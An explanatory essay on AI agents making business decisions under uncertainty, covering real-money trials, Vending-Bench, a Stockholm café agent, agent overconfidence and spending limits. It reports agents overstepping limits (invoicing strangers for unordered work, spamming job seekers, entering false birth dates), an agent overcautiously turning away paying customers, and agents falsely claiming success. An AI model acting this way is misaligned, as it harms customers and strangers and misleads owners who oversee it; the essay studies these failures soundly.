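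Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave twelve older models from four families (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama) questions from psychology experiments, some about preferences and others about beliefs. One preference question has two parts. In the first, you have received $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, you have received $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both parts offer the same final amounts, $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first part and gamble in the second, which violates expected utility theory.

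Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to the preference questions. Claude 3 Opus answered four of the six as most people do, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku three, and the older Claude 2 only one. On the belief questions, which have correct answers, the larger models were more rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two.

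Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback is part of the reason, because it rewards answers that people like. When they told the models to think as a rational investor who uses expected utility, the answers became somewhat more rational, but adding further useful information to that instruction did not help.

The two papers seem to disagree about whether better models move towards expected utility or towards human habits, perhaps because they tested different kinds of models. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the others in Bini and colleagues' sample answered without a separate reasoning stage, which Tak and colleagues found brings choices closer to expected value. If that is the reason, the older results are weak evidence about today's agents, nearly all of which reason before acting.

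### Whether a textbook answer predicts conduct

Ellsberg's urn puzzle appears in many textbooks and lecture notes, so a language model's training data probably includes many copies of both the puzzle and the usual human response. The model may be recalling that response when it answers. One could test this by disguising the puzzle as a business decision. Suppose a shop needs posters printed by Friday and can choose between a printer that delivered half of its 200 past orders on time and a new one with no record. If a model chose the urn with known odds but had no preference between the printers, it would have learned an answer to the puzzle rather than a general attitude to unknown odds.

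Even a genuine attitude toward unknown odds would predict only part of what an agent does. In an urn experiment, a person has two options and can't look inside the urn. An agent running a shop can pay for evidence, look for more options or spend nothing, and it may never compare a known chance with an unknown one. Qwen3-4B's answers would help predict whether it would choose the printer with a track record, but not whether it would think to look for a third printer.

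Both papers also predate the three models in the largest recent trial with real money, so nobody can yet compare how those models answer questions about urns with how they behave in business.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, published the results of its Make Me a Million-Bench on 5 December 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each set up five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

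In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and its agent could start other agents to help. The agents could not contact strangers to make sales. They had to give refunds easily, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that customers could not get just by asking a chatbot.

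All fifteen businesses lost money. The next table combines the losses Andon Labs lists for each business with the revenue Faisal reports. The last column adds the two to estimate what each model spent.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Total loss | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $447 | $447 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $1,013 | $1,711 |
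| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $1,282 | $1,410 |

Fable's eleven sales in the trial brought in $698, and Neon's single sale raised the total to about $826. Summaries can give the impression that all twelve sales together brought in $698. For example, *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives that figure straight after the numbers of sales. The losses came to $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish.

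Fable earned most of its revenue from two businesses. One sold builders the energy reports they need for permits. It made $316 from four sales, or $79 each, but lost $134, so it must have spent about $450. With the same spending, two more sales would have made it profitable. The other business printed funeral programmes on the day of the order. It made $338 from two sales but lost $503, more than any other business in the trial.

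All twelve sales came through Google advertisements. According to Faisal, 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. At 4 per cent, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, and Fable's five businesses would have lost around $70 in total instead of $1,013, assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil. But the comparison is unfair to Fable, because many of the businesses behind the 4 per cent figure have presumably had much longer than three days to improve their websites.

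Andon Labs concluded that the best models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. That conclusion seems reasonable, at least for Fable's permit reports.

### Why Astra hardly traded

Astra ranked first without selling anything. Faisal quotes Andon Labs as saying it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". The calculation was correct in hindsight, because an agent that left all $5,000 in the bank would have lost nothing and beaten every business in the trial.

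An agent that makes this choice after calculating the most profitable strategy is maximizing expected profit and has put the chance of success very low, which is different from ambiguity aversion. In the earlier poster shop example, an owner who was sure that the chance of strong demand was 15 per cent would also leave the money in the bank, without any dislike of unknown odds. A maxmin owner whose range ran from 15 to 60 per cent would do the same, so the decision alone can't show which reason an agent had. 新智元's summary adds that Astra's conclusion came more from pessimism than from data, which fits either reading.

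Astra's conduct had other causes too. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and it asked for human help 21 times. It also read the rule about delivery within 24 hours so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor who was available in time. Doubt about demand doesn't explain turning away buyers who had already appeared. Astra seems to have acted more to avoid exceeding its authority or breaking a rule.

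Astra spent an average of $65 per business on advertising, which was probably too little to learn much. Fable made eleven sales at a rate of 1.7 per cent of clicks, which implies about 650 clicks. Each click therefore cost Fable at most $2.64, the figure if all its spending went on advertising. At that price, $65 buys about 25 clicks, and a product as good as Fable's average would make no sales from them about two times in three. Astra could therefore hardly tell a bad product from bad luck. It could have saved the money or spent more of it on testing one idea properly.

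The three models also differed in what they would do to get past an obstacle. Neon completed tasks that the others passed to a human, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date. This difference in behavior could matter far more to an owner than the $53 per business that put Fable just ahead of Neon on average losses.

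The length of the trial also favoured caution. Suppose a business spends $300 on its website and first advertisements and then earns $10 a day. After 77 hours it has earned $32, so the results show a loss of $268. It would break even after a month and be well ahead after a year, but the trial is too short to tell it apart from a business that would never have earned anything. Repeat customers, reviews and a place in search results all take more than three days to build, so an agent aiming only for a high final ranking was right not to invest in them.

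### A simulated business with a pattern to learn

Andon Labs also ran a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, with very different results. An agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try to switch the goods after agreeing to a deal. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business and unhappy customers demand refunds.

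By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the ranking with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, about 31 times its starting money. The Astra model that sold nothing in the real trial was a later one from the same line. Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,182, and the tenth-place model finished with $7,343. Andon Labs found that the best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and were good at getting low prices from suppliers.

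Sales in the simulation depend on the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price, among other things. An agent can charge $2.50 for a drink one week and $2 the next and compare the results, and by the end of the year it has sales records for 52 Saturdays. At first it does not know the odds of selling 30 drinks on a warm Saturday, but it can estimate them from those records. This turns much of the uncertainty into what Knight called risk. The permit-report business, by contrast, made four sales before the trial ended, too few to estimate the odds.

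Andon Labs had also made the largest decision in advance by choosing a vending machine and putting it on a street in San Francisco, where customers would find it without advertising. The agent still had to find products and suppliers, so the task was partly open-ended. But it never had to judge whether there was demand for a vending machine in San Francisco, while Fable, Astra and Neon each had to answer that kind of question five times.

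Doing nothing also has different results in the two trials. The simulated vending machine costs $2 a day to run, and a run ends early if the agent can't pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. An agent that did nothing would use up its $500 in 250 days and then go bankrupt. In the real trial, an agent that did nothing would have done better than every business. A cautious model can therefore do badly in the simulation and well in the real trial even if it judges the odds equally well in both.

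### Real machines, a shop and a café

The simulation differs from the fifteen businesses in at least two ways: an agent can learn its demand patterns, and its customers are not real. Real vending machines help separate these differences. People in an office buy snacks in fairly regular patterns, so an agent can learn from its records, but it has to deal with real people.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of the agents the company put in charge of real machines in 2025 had made a meaningful profit, although staff regularly stepped in. One customer found nothing he wanted to buy and asked to pay for future purchases. The agent, which ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, decided to sell him credits at its reduced happy-hour price. Andon Labs describes this as effectively a loan on terrible terms. A customer had also asked the agent to include scores for trust and business in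 every message, and it seemed to prioritize those scores over profit.

Journalists at the Wall Street Journal later talked a similar machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The agents failed because customers could manipulate them, even though demand for snacks was learnable. This is evidence that unmeasurable uncertainty does not explain every loss.

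It is also evidence about older models. Anthropic's office machine, which it ran with Andon Labs, did better in a second phase. IntuitionLabs points out in *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) that the companies had changed the model, the instructions, the tools and the division of roles at once. Any of these changes could have caused the improvement. An owner whose agent is losing money might therefore try clearer instructions or better bookkeeping tools before deciding that the market is unpredictable.

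Andon Labs has since moved on to a larger business, a café in Stockholm that its agent Mona has run since April 2026. People make the coffee and take instructions from Mona over the messaging service Slack. According to Futurism, Mona started with a budget of $21,000 and ran on Google's Gemini. In its first weeks the café took in $5,700 in sales, and more than $16,000 of the budget was gone.

Some of that money went on strange purchases, including thousands of rubber gloves. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs describing others. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff told it this, it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. After fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such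 purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

None of these mistakes involved unknown odds. Mona could have asked the barista whether the café has a stove. Staff at Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. An agent that no longer has last week's orders in its context window may order the same thing again, even if its customers are predictable.

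The café was still losing money in November, after about seven months. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Seven months is long enough to learn how many customers to expect on a given day, so a short trial can't explain this failure. If very few people want coffee there, a better forecast would not make the café profitable. Mona would have to attract more customers, or Andon Labs would have to close it.

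The company's shop in San Francisco was also losing money in September 2026. Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the shop's employees were nevertheless happy with their AI manager.

### Seven agents told to make money

Bottleneck Labs gave its agents more freedom than Andon Labs did. In the experiment it published in September 2026, seven agents running on different models each had an unlocked computer, an email address, $300 in a bank account and 72 hours. No customer paid them anything, and the only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself.

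The agents learned almost nothing about demand. Bottleneck Labs counted 11 genuine visitors across all seven businesses. Even if each had been as likely to buy as Fable's visitors were, the chance of no sales would have been about five in six. The agents' main difficulty was getting anyone to look at their products. Most of them paused themselves for the majority of the time, and the agent running on Muse did so for more than 40 hours straight.

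The agent running on Qwen 3.8 was more active. It offered to check public software projects for problems and sent free reports to their owners. When its email provider limited how much it could send, it bought a subscription to a second one, which soon blocked it. It then noticed that the payment company Stripe emails customers whenever a business issues an invoice. It sent 50 invoices to strangers for detailed checks that nobody had ordered, with amounts between $49 and $599 and a total of $12,350. Its written reasoning shows that it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was a "legitimate sales action".

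An agent running on Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them offers to rewrite their CVs. One recipient complained publicly of receiving about three emails a day. When this agent reached its email limit, it also sent $81 worth of invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled every invoice after learning what they were doing.

The invoices illustrate unawareness on the principal's side. The $300 budget did not prevent them, because sending a $599 invoice uses almost none of it. The agents sent them only after other ways of reaching customers had failed. An agent with a broad goal and no promising options may start looking for options that its principal would have ruled out if anyone had thought of them.

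Andon Labs' ban on contacting strangers may be one reason nothing similar happened in its trial. The models also differed, so nobody can say how much the ban contributed. The ban removed a way of finding customers that many human founders rely on, which probably reduced sales.

Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier trial in which an agent took over an existing product, a simple iPhone app with 61 users. The agent had 24 hours to grow the business as much as possible. It made several sensible changes to the app's code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach new customers. The app gained five users and no new revenue, and the trial lost $447.

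### Unknown odds or something else

The results from the simulation and the fifteen businesses fit Knight's distinction well. Models multiply their money when sales follow a pattern they can learn, but lose it when they must decide what to sell with no record to learn from. The real machines and the café fit less well, because the agents running them lost money even though they had time to learn the pattern. Several other explanations could account for part of the difference.

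Shortage of money is probably one of the weaker explanations. Fable spent an average of $342 of the $1,000 each business had, and Neon spent $282. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents together spent only about $360 of their $2,100. Most of these agents stopped spending long before their money ran out, though a few dollars might still have been too little to start a worthwhile investment. The cost of the models is a bigger problem. Bottleneck Labs paid about $2,800 for computing during its trial, nearly eight times what the agents spent on their businesses.

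Poor memory could explain many of the café agent's odd orders. Vending-Bench 2 gives agents tools for taking notes and setting reminders, so part of the gap between its results and the café's may come from better record-keeping rather than more predictable customers. Giving a café agent the same tools and changing nothing else would be an easy way to test this.

Time matters for the three-day trials, but much less for the café. Chance also matters, because each model ran only five businesses. Without the funeral programmes, Fable's average loss would have been about $128 rather than $203, and Astra's losses ranged from $18 to $254. Another five businesses could easily put Neon ahead of Fable, but Astra would probably lose less than either when sales are rare, because it spends little.

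The trial's most serious gap is the lack of a human comparison group. Fifteen human founders with the same $1,000 each, 77 hours and ban on contacting strangers might also have lost money in every business. An owner could then learn more from the trial about three-day businesses than about AI. If a third of the founders had made a profit, the agents' failure would look much worse, and researchers could ask whether those founders had estimated demand better, chosen better products or persuaded more visitors to buy.

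A direct test of Knight's distinction would vary only the agents' information about the odds. Researchers could give one group of agents a year of sales records from comparable businesses and another group no records, keeping money, time and rules the same. If the records made little difference, the trouble would lie in selling, memory or judgment about people. Researchers could also change demand halfway through the simulated year for a reason absent from the earlier data. A model that had only learned the old pattern would keep ordering the same stock, while one that could handle unfamiliar conditions would respond to the unsold drinks by testing something else.

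## Overconfident forecasts and too much delegation

Suppose the agent studies the market and puts the chance of strong demand for the posters at 77 per cent. An owner who believes this will probably let the agent launch the shop. The figure may be too high because the agent tends to overrate its chances, or because it scored a hundred ideas and reported the one with the highest score, which was inflated by chance. The owner may also trust a precise, fluent forecast more than it deserves.

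### Agents that overrate their own work

A forecaster is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often events happen, so events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. An agent is *overconfident* if it succeeds less often than it predicts, or if the ranges it gives are too narrow.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that require changes to about four files on average. A second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after it ended. In one version of the final estimate, the second agent had to look for bugs first.

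| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | Forecast after | Forecast after a bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The forecasts also barely distinguished successes from failures. When a success was paired with a failure, GPT's forecast after the work ended was higher for the success only 58 per cent of the time, Claude's 55 per cent and Gemini's 51 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The forecasts made beforehand did slightly better, although the difference could be due to chance. In one case, an agent put the chance of successfully adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser at 45 per cent, because the exact name of the setting would be hard to find. It raised the figure to 82 per cent after reading a plausible-looking solution, but the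 solution failed.

In the poster shop's payoff table, Launch has an expected value of +$13,100 if the chance of strong demand is 0.77 and −$3,400 if it is 0.22, so an error as large as Gemini's would make a bad investment look very profitable. But Gemini's error came from coding tasks that took at most about fifteen minutes each, after which automatic tests showed whether the solution worked. Nobody has a similar record for agents' business forecasts, so the error there could be larger or smaller. Newer models also solve more coding problems, which would shrink the gap between predicted and actual success rates even if their forecasts stayed the same.

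An agent that overestimates its chance of success can lose money even when its decisions are rational given that estimate. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that perfectly predicted its own success would earn 50 cents per contract offered. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from their failures to accept fewer contracts and earned much more. Others, such as GPT-4.1, kept accepting nearly as many and earned about nothing.

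Progress reports do not reliably correct overconfident forecasts. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, confidence usually fell as the work went on, but it fell about as much when the agent succeeded as when it failed. In a similar test by Barkan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The results may differ because those models judged their own work, while Kaddour and colleagues used a separate agent to judge it.

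### A useful ranking with unusable numbers

Overconfident forecasts can still help an owner decide which tasks to try first. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested five models on simulated shopping, household and website tasks. In one shopping test, GPT-5.1 gave successful attempts higher confidence than failed ones 86 per cent of the time. Yet its stated confidence differed from its actual success rate by 48 percentage points on average, a gap called the calibration error. Across all the tests of GPT-5.1, this error ranged from 24 to 66 points. An owner could use such scores to rank ten tasks, but could not tell from a score of 0.5 whether a task has the one-in-three chance of success that Launch needs.

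Some of the ranking may come from the length of the attempts rather than from self-knowledge. Failed attempts at the household tasks usually took more steps, and counting steps separated successes from failures about as well as one common way of combining the agent's confidence scores.

A single confidence score also mixes doubt about the work with doubt about what the owner wants. An agent might be 90 per cent sure that it can finish a task the owner did not mean to give it. Matsnev asked agents for two numbers, one for each kind of doubt, and removed important details from half the tasks in two of the tests. When doubt about the owner's wishes was high, the agent had to ask for clarification. With this rule, GPT-5.1 asked about 48 per cent of the incomplete household requests, up from 26 per cent, but still only a tenth of the incomplete shopping requests. Average success across all models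 and tests fell from 28.6 to 27.0 per cent, perhaps because the extra questions distracted the agents, though a drop that small could be chance.

When agents do not ask what an unclear instruction means, they often guess. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave agents 30 ambiguous computer tasks. On average, the agents set out to act on an unsafe assumption in 74 per cent of them. One task was to tidy a folder with a script, but the folder held two scripts. Agents often ran one without reading it, and it deleted every file.

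### Asking for faults instead of approval

Looking for bugs gave the best-calibrated forecasts of any method Kaddour and colleagues tried. In one task where the solution failed, an ordinary reviewer judged the one-line change sensible and put the chance of success at 85 per cent. The reviewer looking for bugs put it at 25 per cent, after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the new information.

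For GPT, though, the bug hunt lowered forecasts by about 11 points for successes and 12 for failures, so subtracting a fixed amount would have worked just as well. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered forecasts more for failures than for successes, which would be evidence of better judgment, but neither difference was statistically significant. The method cost 52 cents per solution instead of 23.

A reviewer that judges only whether the work succeeded is easier to fool. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that carry out tasks in everyday apps. Among agents that explicitly announce when they have finished, the agent claimed success in 75.8 per cent of failures. AI reviewers missed many false claims because they treated confident wording, or a long series of actions, as evidence that the work was done. A program that checked only which functions the agent had called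 did much better. An owner can likewise check the bank account and the supplier's confirmation before reading the agent's summary.

Adversarial review is attractive for a new business because it needs no past outcomes. A reviewer could discover that the agent misquoted the printing price or never checked who owned the photographs, but reading the plan more carefully would not show whether strangers will buy the posters. If the reviewer lowered the forecast from 77 to 62 per cent, the owner would need past outcomes to know whether 62 was still too high, as it was for Gemini.

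### Recalibrating from past outcomes

If an agent's forecasts are wrong in a predictable way, the owner can use its record to correct them. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, do this using everything the agent wrote during a task. Their method computes 48 statistics from the probabilities the language model gave to each piece of text, such as how much confidence varied within a step and how it changed between steps. A simple formula, fitted to past attempts with known results, turns these statistics into a probability of success.

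On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, the agent's stated confidence had a calibration error of 66 points, compared with 3 for the formula Zhang and colleagues fitted. But when they fitted the formula to a different test of multiple-choice questions and applied it to the same exam, the error was 50 points. The formula transferred much better between two similar kinds of factual question. A formula fitted to seven other tests together had an error of 12 points on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, compared with 38 for a simple confidence measure. The method also needs the model's internal text probabilities, which most commercial providers do not share, as Matsnev points out.

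Another option is to train the agent. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains a small model by rewarding confidence that matches the eventual result of a whole task. Before training, the model's confidence distinguished successes from failures barely better than chance. Afterwards, its confidence was higher for a successful case than for a failed one 68 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the test. Most of the improvement came from recognising which tasks were too hard. Given two attempts at the same task, the agent still had trouble telling which would succeed. The shop's owner might therefore get an agent that recognises that poster shops are difficult but cannot tell whether this launch is going well.

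Calibration alone is also a low standard. If Gemini had forecast 22 per cent for all 100 coding tasks, its average forecast would have been exactly right, but the forecasts would have been useless for choosing between tasks.

All these methods need labelled outcomes, usually hundreds of them, and few owners have launched hundreds of shops. A smaller record can still help when a forecast is badly wrong. Suppose an agent has launched fifteen comparable ventures and all of them failed. Fifteen straight failures would happen only about once in 440 times if the agent's true success rate were one third, the rate at which Launch breaks even, and about once in twenty if it were 18 per cent. The owner could therefore reject a 77 per cent forecast without knowing the true rate. But the owner must first decide which ventures are comparable, and Knight thought this was usually impossible for major business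 decisions.

### The best of many noisy scores

Even an agent with unbiased estimates can mislead an owner who always picks the idea with the highest one. If an agent estimates the profit from several ideas, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the idea with the highest estimate will often be one the agent overrated. On average, its profit will therefore fall short of the estimate. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

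*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their simplest case, in which every option is equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The next table applies it to ideas that would each lose $1,000. The agent's estimates have a standard deviation of $4,000 around the true value.

| Ideas scored | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | Average best score | True value |
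|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| 3 | 0.85 | +$2,400 | −$1,000 |
| 10 | 1.54 | +$5,160 | −$1,000 |
| 100 | 2.51 | +$9,030 | −$1,000 |

*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives the average gap between the highest and lowest of 100 random draws as 5.015 standard deviations, and the figure for 100 ideas is half that gap. A human consultant might have time to assess three ideas, while an agent can assess a hundred in an afternoon. Going from ten ideas to a hundred adds almost $4,000 to the apparent profit without improving any of them.

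This is the worst case, because real ideas differ in quality and a longer search may find a better one. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, picking the highest score finds the best option 73 per cent of the time. That score is still too high by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler (2007) published this figure as a correction to their original 0.22, after finding a mistake in their simulation.

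The curse is weaker when the ideas share the same errors. If the agent misjudges how much people spend on decoration, it misjudges all its poster ideas together, so no idea gains an advantage over the others. A correlation of 0.75 between the errors, for example, halves the excess for ten ideas. But if the shared error is general optimism, as in the coding experiments, it inflates every score, and selection then inflates the best one further.

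Noisy scoring especially favours novel ideas. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* shows how a very uncertain estimate can overtake better-supported ones. Suppose ten ideas are all worth nothing. The agent has good records for nine, with errors of about $1,000, and almost no evidence for the tenth, with errors of about $8,000. The tenth scores highest about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if all the errors were the same size, and when it does, its score is more than $7,000 too high on average. An agent that searches widely and reports its best idea will therefore tend to report ideas with little evidence behind them.

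The curse also affects the choice of agent. Suppose an owner tests ten agents on 100 situations each, and every agent would decide well in 80 per cent of situations. Each agent's score has a standard error of 4 points, so the highest of the ten scores will average about 86 per cent. An owner who uses that score to decide how much to delegate will delegate too much.

### Correcting the winning score

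Smith and Winkler recommend combining each score with a prior. If m is the average true value of such ideas, τ the standard deviation of their true values and σ the standard deviation of the scoring errors, the corrected value is

m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (score − m)

The correction moves each score towards the average, and moves it further when the score is noisier. If all the scores are equally noisy, the ranking stays the same, but the best idea may now look worse than leaving the money in the bank. If some scores are noisier than others, the ranking can change too. If the prior and the error sizes are right, the corrected score of the chosen idea no longer overstates its value on average.

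In an example where the best score from a hundred ideas is $9,030, m is −$1,000 and σ is $4,000, the corrected value is about −$400 if τ is $1,000, so the owner should hold. The corrected value is about +$1,000 if τ is $2,000 and about +$4,000 if τ is $4,000. The decision depends on τ, which measures how much such ideas really vary in value, and the owner of a new kind of business has never observed that variation.

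Luke Muehlhauser called the Bayesian solution "straightforward" in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. A former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell disagrees in *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. The analyst accepts that the correction may work very well for organisations with plenty of past estimates and measured results, but argues that novel projects have no such data and that inventing a prior to replace it only hides the problem.

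I think the owner can sometimes do better than invent one.

The hundred scores contain some of the missing information. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate a prior from a whole batch of options. If the standard deviation is $4,500 for the scores and $4,000 for the errors, it must be about $2,100 for the true values. But the owner has to know the size of the errors to work this out. Scoring the ideas again would show how much the agent's estimates vary between attempts. It would not reveal a mistake that the agent repeats every time, because that mistake would look like a real difference between ideas.

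An owner who can't settle on one value of τ can apply the correction with several. If the result is positive for all of them, the idea is still worth pursuing. In the example, the result ranges from −$400 to +$4,000, so a maxmin owner would hold.

With fresh evidence, the owner doesn't need a prior. If the owner picks the best of a hundred ideas and then gets a second, independent estimate of that idea alone, the second estimate averages −$1,000, the idea's true value. A small trial with real customers can provide such an estimate. Asking the same agent again probably can't, because it may repeat its first mistake.

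### People who read the forecast

An owner who knew an agent's record could discount its forecasts. There is little evidence on whether people do this, but one experiment is discouraging. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, showed nearly 300 managers and executives recent share prices for the chip company Nvidia and asked them to predict the price a month later. Half then consulted ChatGPT, half talked to each other, and everyone could revise their forecast. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts got worse, while the people who talked to each other became more cautious and their forecasts improved.

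The result about confidence is more convincing than the result about accuracy. Everyone was forecasting Nvidia's share price on about the same date, so if the shares had soared that month, the optimists would have looked more accurate. Also, no group reconsidered their forecasts alone, so some of the difference may come from colleagues encouraging caution.

The AI's advice may have been too optimistic to begin with. The researchers chose Nvidia because its share price had risen so much (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models overestimate how much recent trends in share prices will continue. The models' forecasts were too optimistic and their ranges too narrow. Executives who relied on such a forecast would have adopted both errors.

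Asking several models for a second opinion can make this worse. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, three models predicted whether coding tasks would succeed before the work began. All three agreed in 87 per cent of cases, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. The models clearly made the same errors, so their agreement was no reason to trust the predictions. When the models had to look for faults, they agreed in only 44 per cent of cases, and 38 per cent of the shared predictions were right.

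An owner who totally trusts an agent, as defined earlier, takes its forecasts at face value. The forecasts of the three coding models did not justify that trust.

### Forecasts that are too cautious

Correcting for overconfidence can go too far. Suppose the true chance of strong demand is 45 per cent, which gives Launch an expected value of +$3,500. An agent that puts the chance at 25 per cent will calculate −$2,500 and leave the money in the bank. Three quarters of the way through the coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast was 17 per cent, although it succeeded 27 per cent of the time. Stopping every task with a low forecast would have ended some that went on to succeed.

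Underconfidence is also harder to notice than overconfidence, because the accounts show the losses from a failed shop but not the profits missed by never opening a good one. If the owner blames the agent only for losses, its forecasts could become steadily more pessimistic without anyone noticing the missed profits. An agent that hardly trades, as Astra did, also produces little evidence about which businesses might have worked. The owner could get some by occasionally funding a small trial of an idea the agent rejected.

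Asking for a range instead of a single figure shows the owner how much the agent doesn't know, but a range can be too wide to help. If the agent puts the chance of strong demand between 5 and 95 per cent, it is probably right, but the expected value of Launch could then be anywhere from −$8,500 to +$18,500.

Statisticians discourage both kinds of bad range by penalising width as well as misses. For a range that should contain the result 90 per cent of the time, one standard penalty is

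width + 20 × (distance by which the result falls outside the range)

Suppose one agent always predicts first-month sales of between $0 and $10,000, and another predicts $1,000 to $2,000. If sales are $2,200, the first agent's penalty is 10,000 and the second's is 1,000 + 20 × 200 = 5,000, so the second does better even though sales fell outside its range. If sales are $2,600, the second agent's penalty rises to 13,000 and the first does better.

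The owner can apply this test only to quantities that somebody will eventually observe, such as sales, costs and delivery times. Nobody will observe the probability of strong demand, p, so the owner can't test a range for it. Even for sales, the owner needs repeated forecasts before the penalties give much information about how well the ranges were chosen. A well-calibrated 90 per cent range misses one time in ten, so after a single launch the owner can't tell a badly chosen range from an unlucky one.

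## Limits and oversight when forecasts cannot be checked

An owner who can't check the agent's forecast can still decide how much money the agent can access, which of its actions need approval, and when it has to stop. These limits don't depend on the chance of strong demand, but each has drawbacks and can fail.

### Loss caps

If the owner moves $1,000 into a separate account and gives the agent access only to that balance, the owner loses at most $1,000, whether the chance of strong demand is 60 per cent or 1 per cent. The cap holds even if the business fails for a reason nobody listed, provided the failure causes no losses outside the account.

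The cap fails if the agent can take on debts as well as spend money. An agent that signs a 12-month lease at $900 a month has committed the owner to $10,800, although only the first month's rent has left the account. Overdrafts and supplier credit cause the same problem. The owner can give the agent a prepaid card and tell suppliers that only the owner may sign contracts. Without that notice, the owner can be bound by a deal that the other side reasonably believed the agent had authority to make. Running the shop through a limited company also helps, because the company's creditors can normally claim only its assets unless the owner has guaranteed a debt.

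Small caps also add up. A hundred agents with $1,000 each expose the owner to a loss of $100,000, and copies of one model may lose it all at the same time. Some agents can start other agents, so capping the account they share is safer than capping each agent. Limits that reset add up over time, so a card limit of $100 a day allows $36,500 of spending a year.

A cap can encourage recklessness. If the agent has $200 left and a target of $1,500 by the end of the year, careful trading will not reach the target, but a risky bet might. The owner can avoid this by ending the trial while the agent still has enough money to trade sensibly.

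### Staged funding

Under staged funding, the owner releases the money in parts, and each part after the first depends on results the owner can see. The poster shop's agent might get $1,000 now, another $3,000 if it sells 40 posters to strangers, and the last $6,000 if ten of those buyers come back.

Suppose a bad business reaches each target by luck 30 per cent of the time, and a good one reaches each target 80 per cent of the time. On average, the owner puts this much into a bad business:

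1,000 + 0.3 × 3,000 + 0.09 × 6,000 = $2,440

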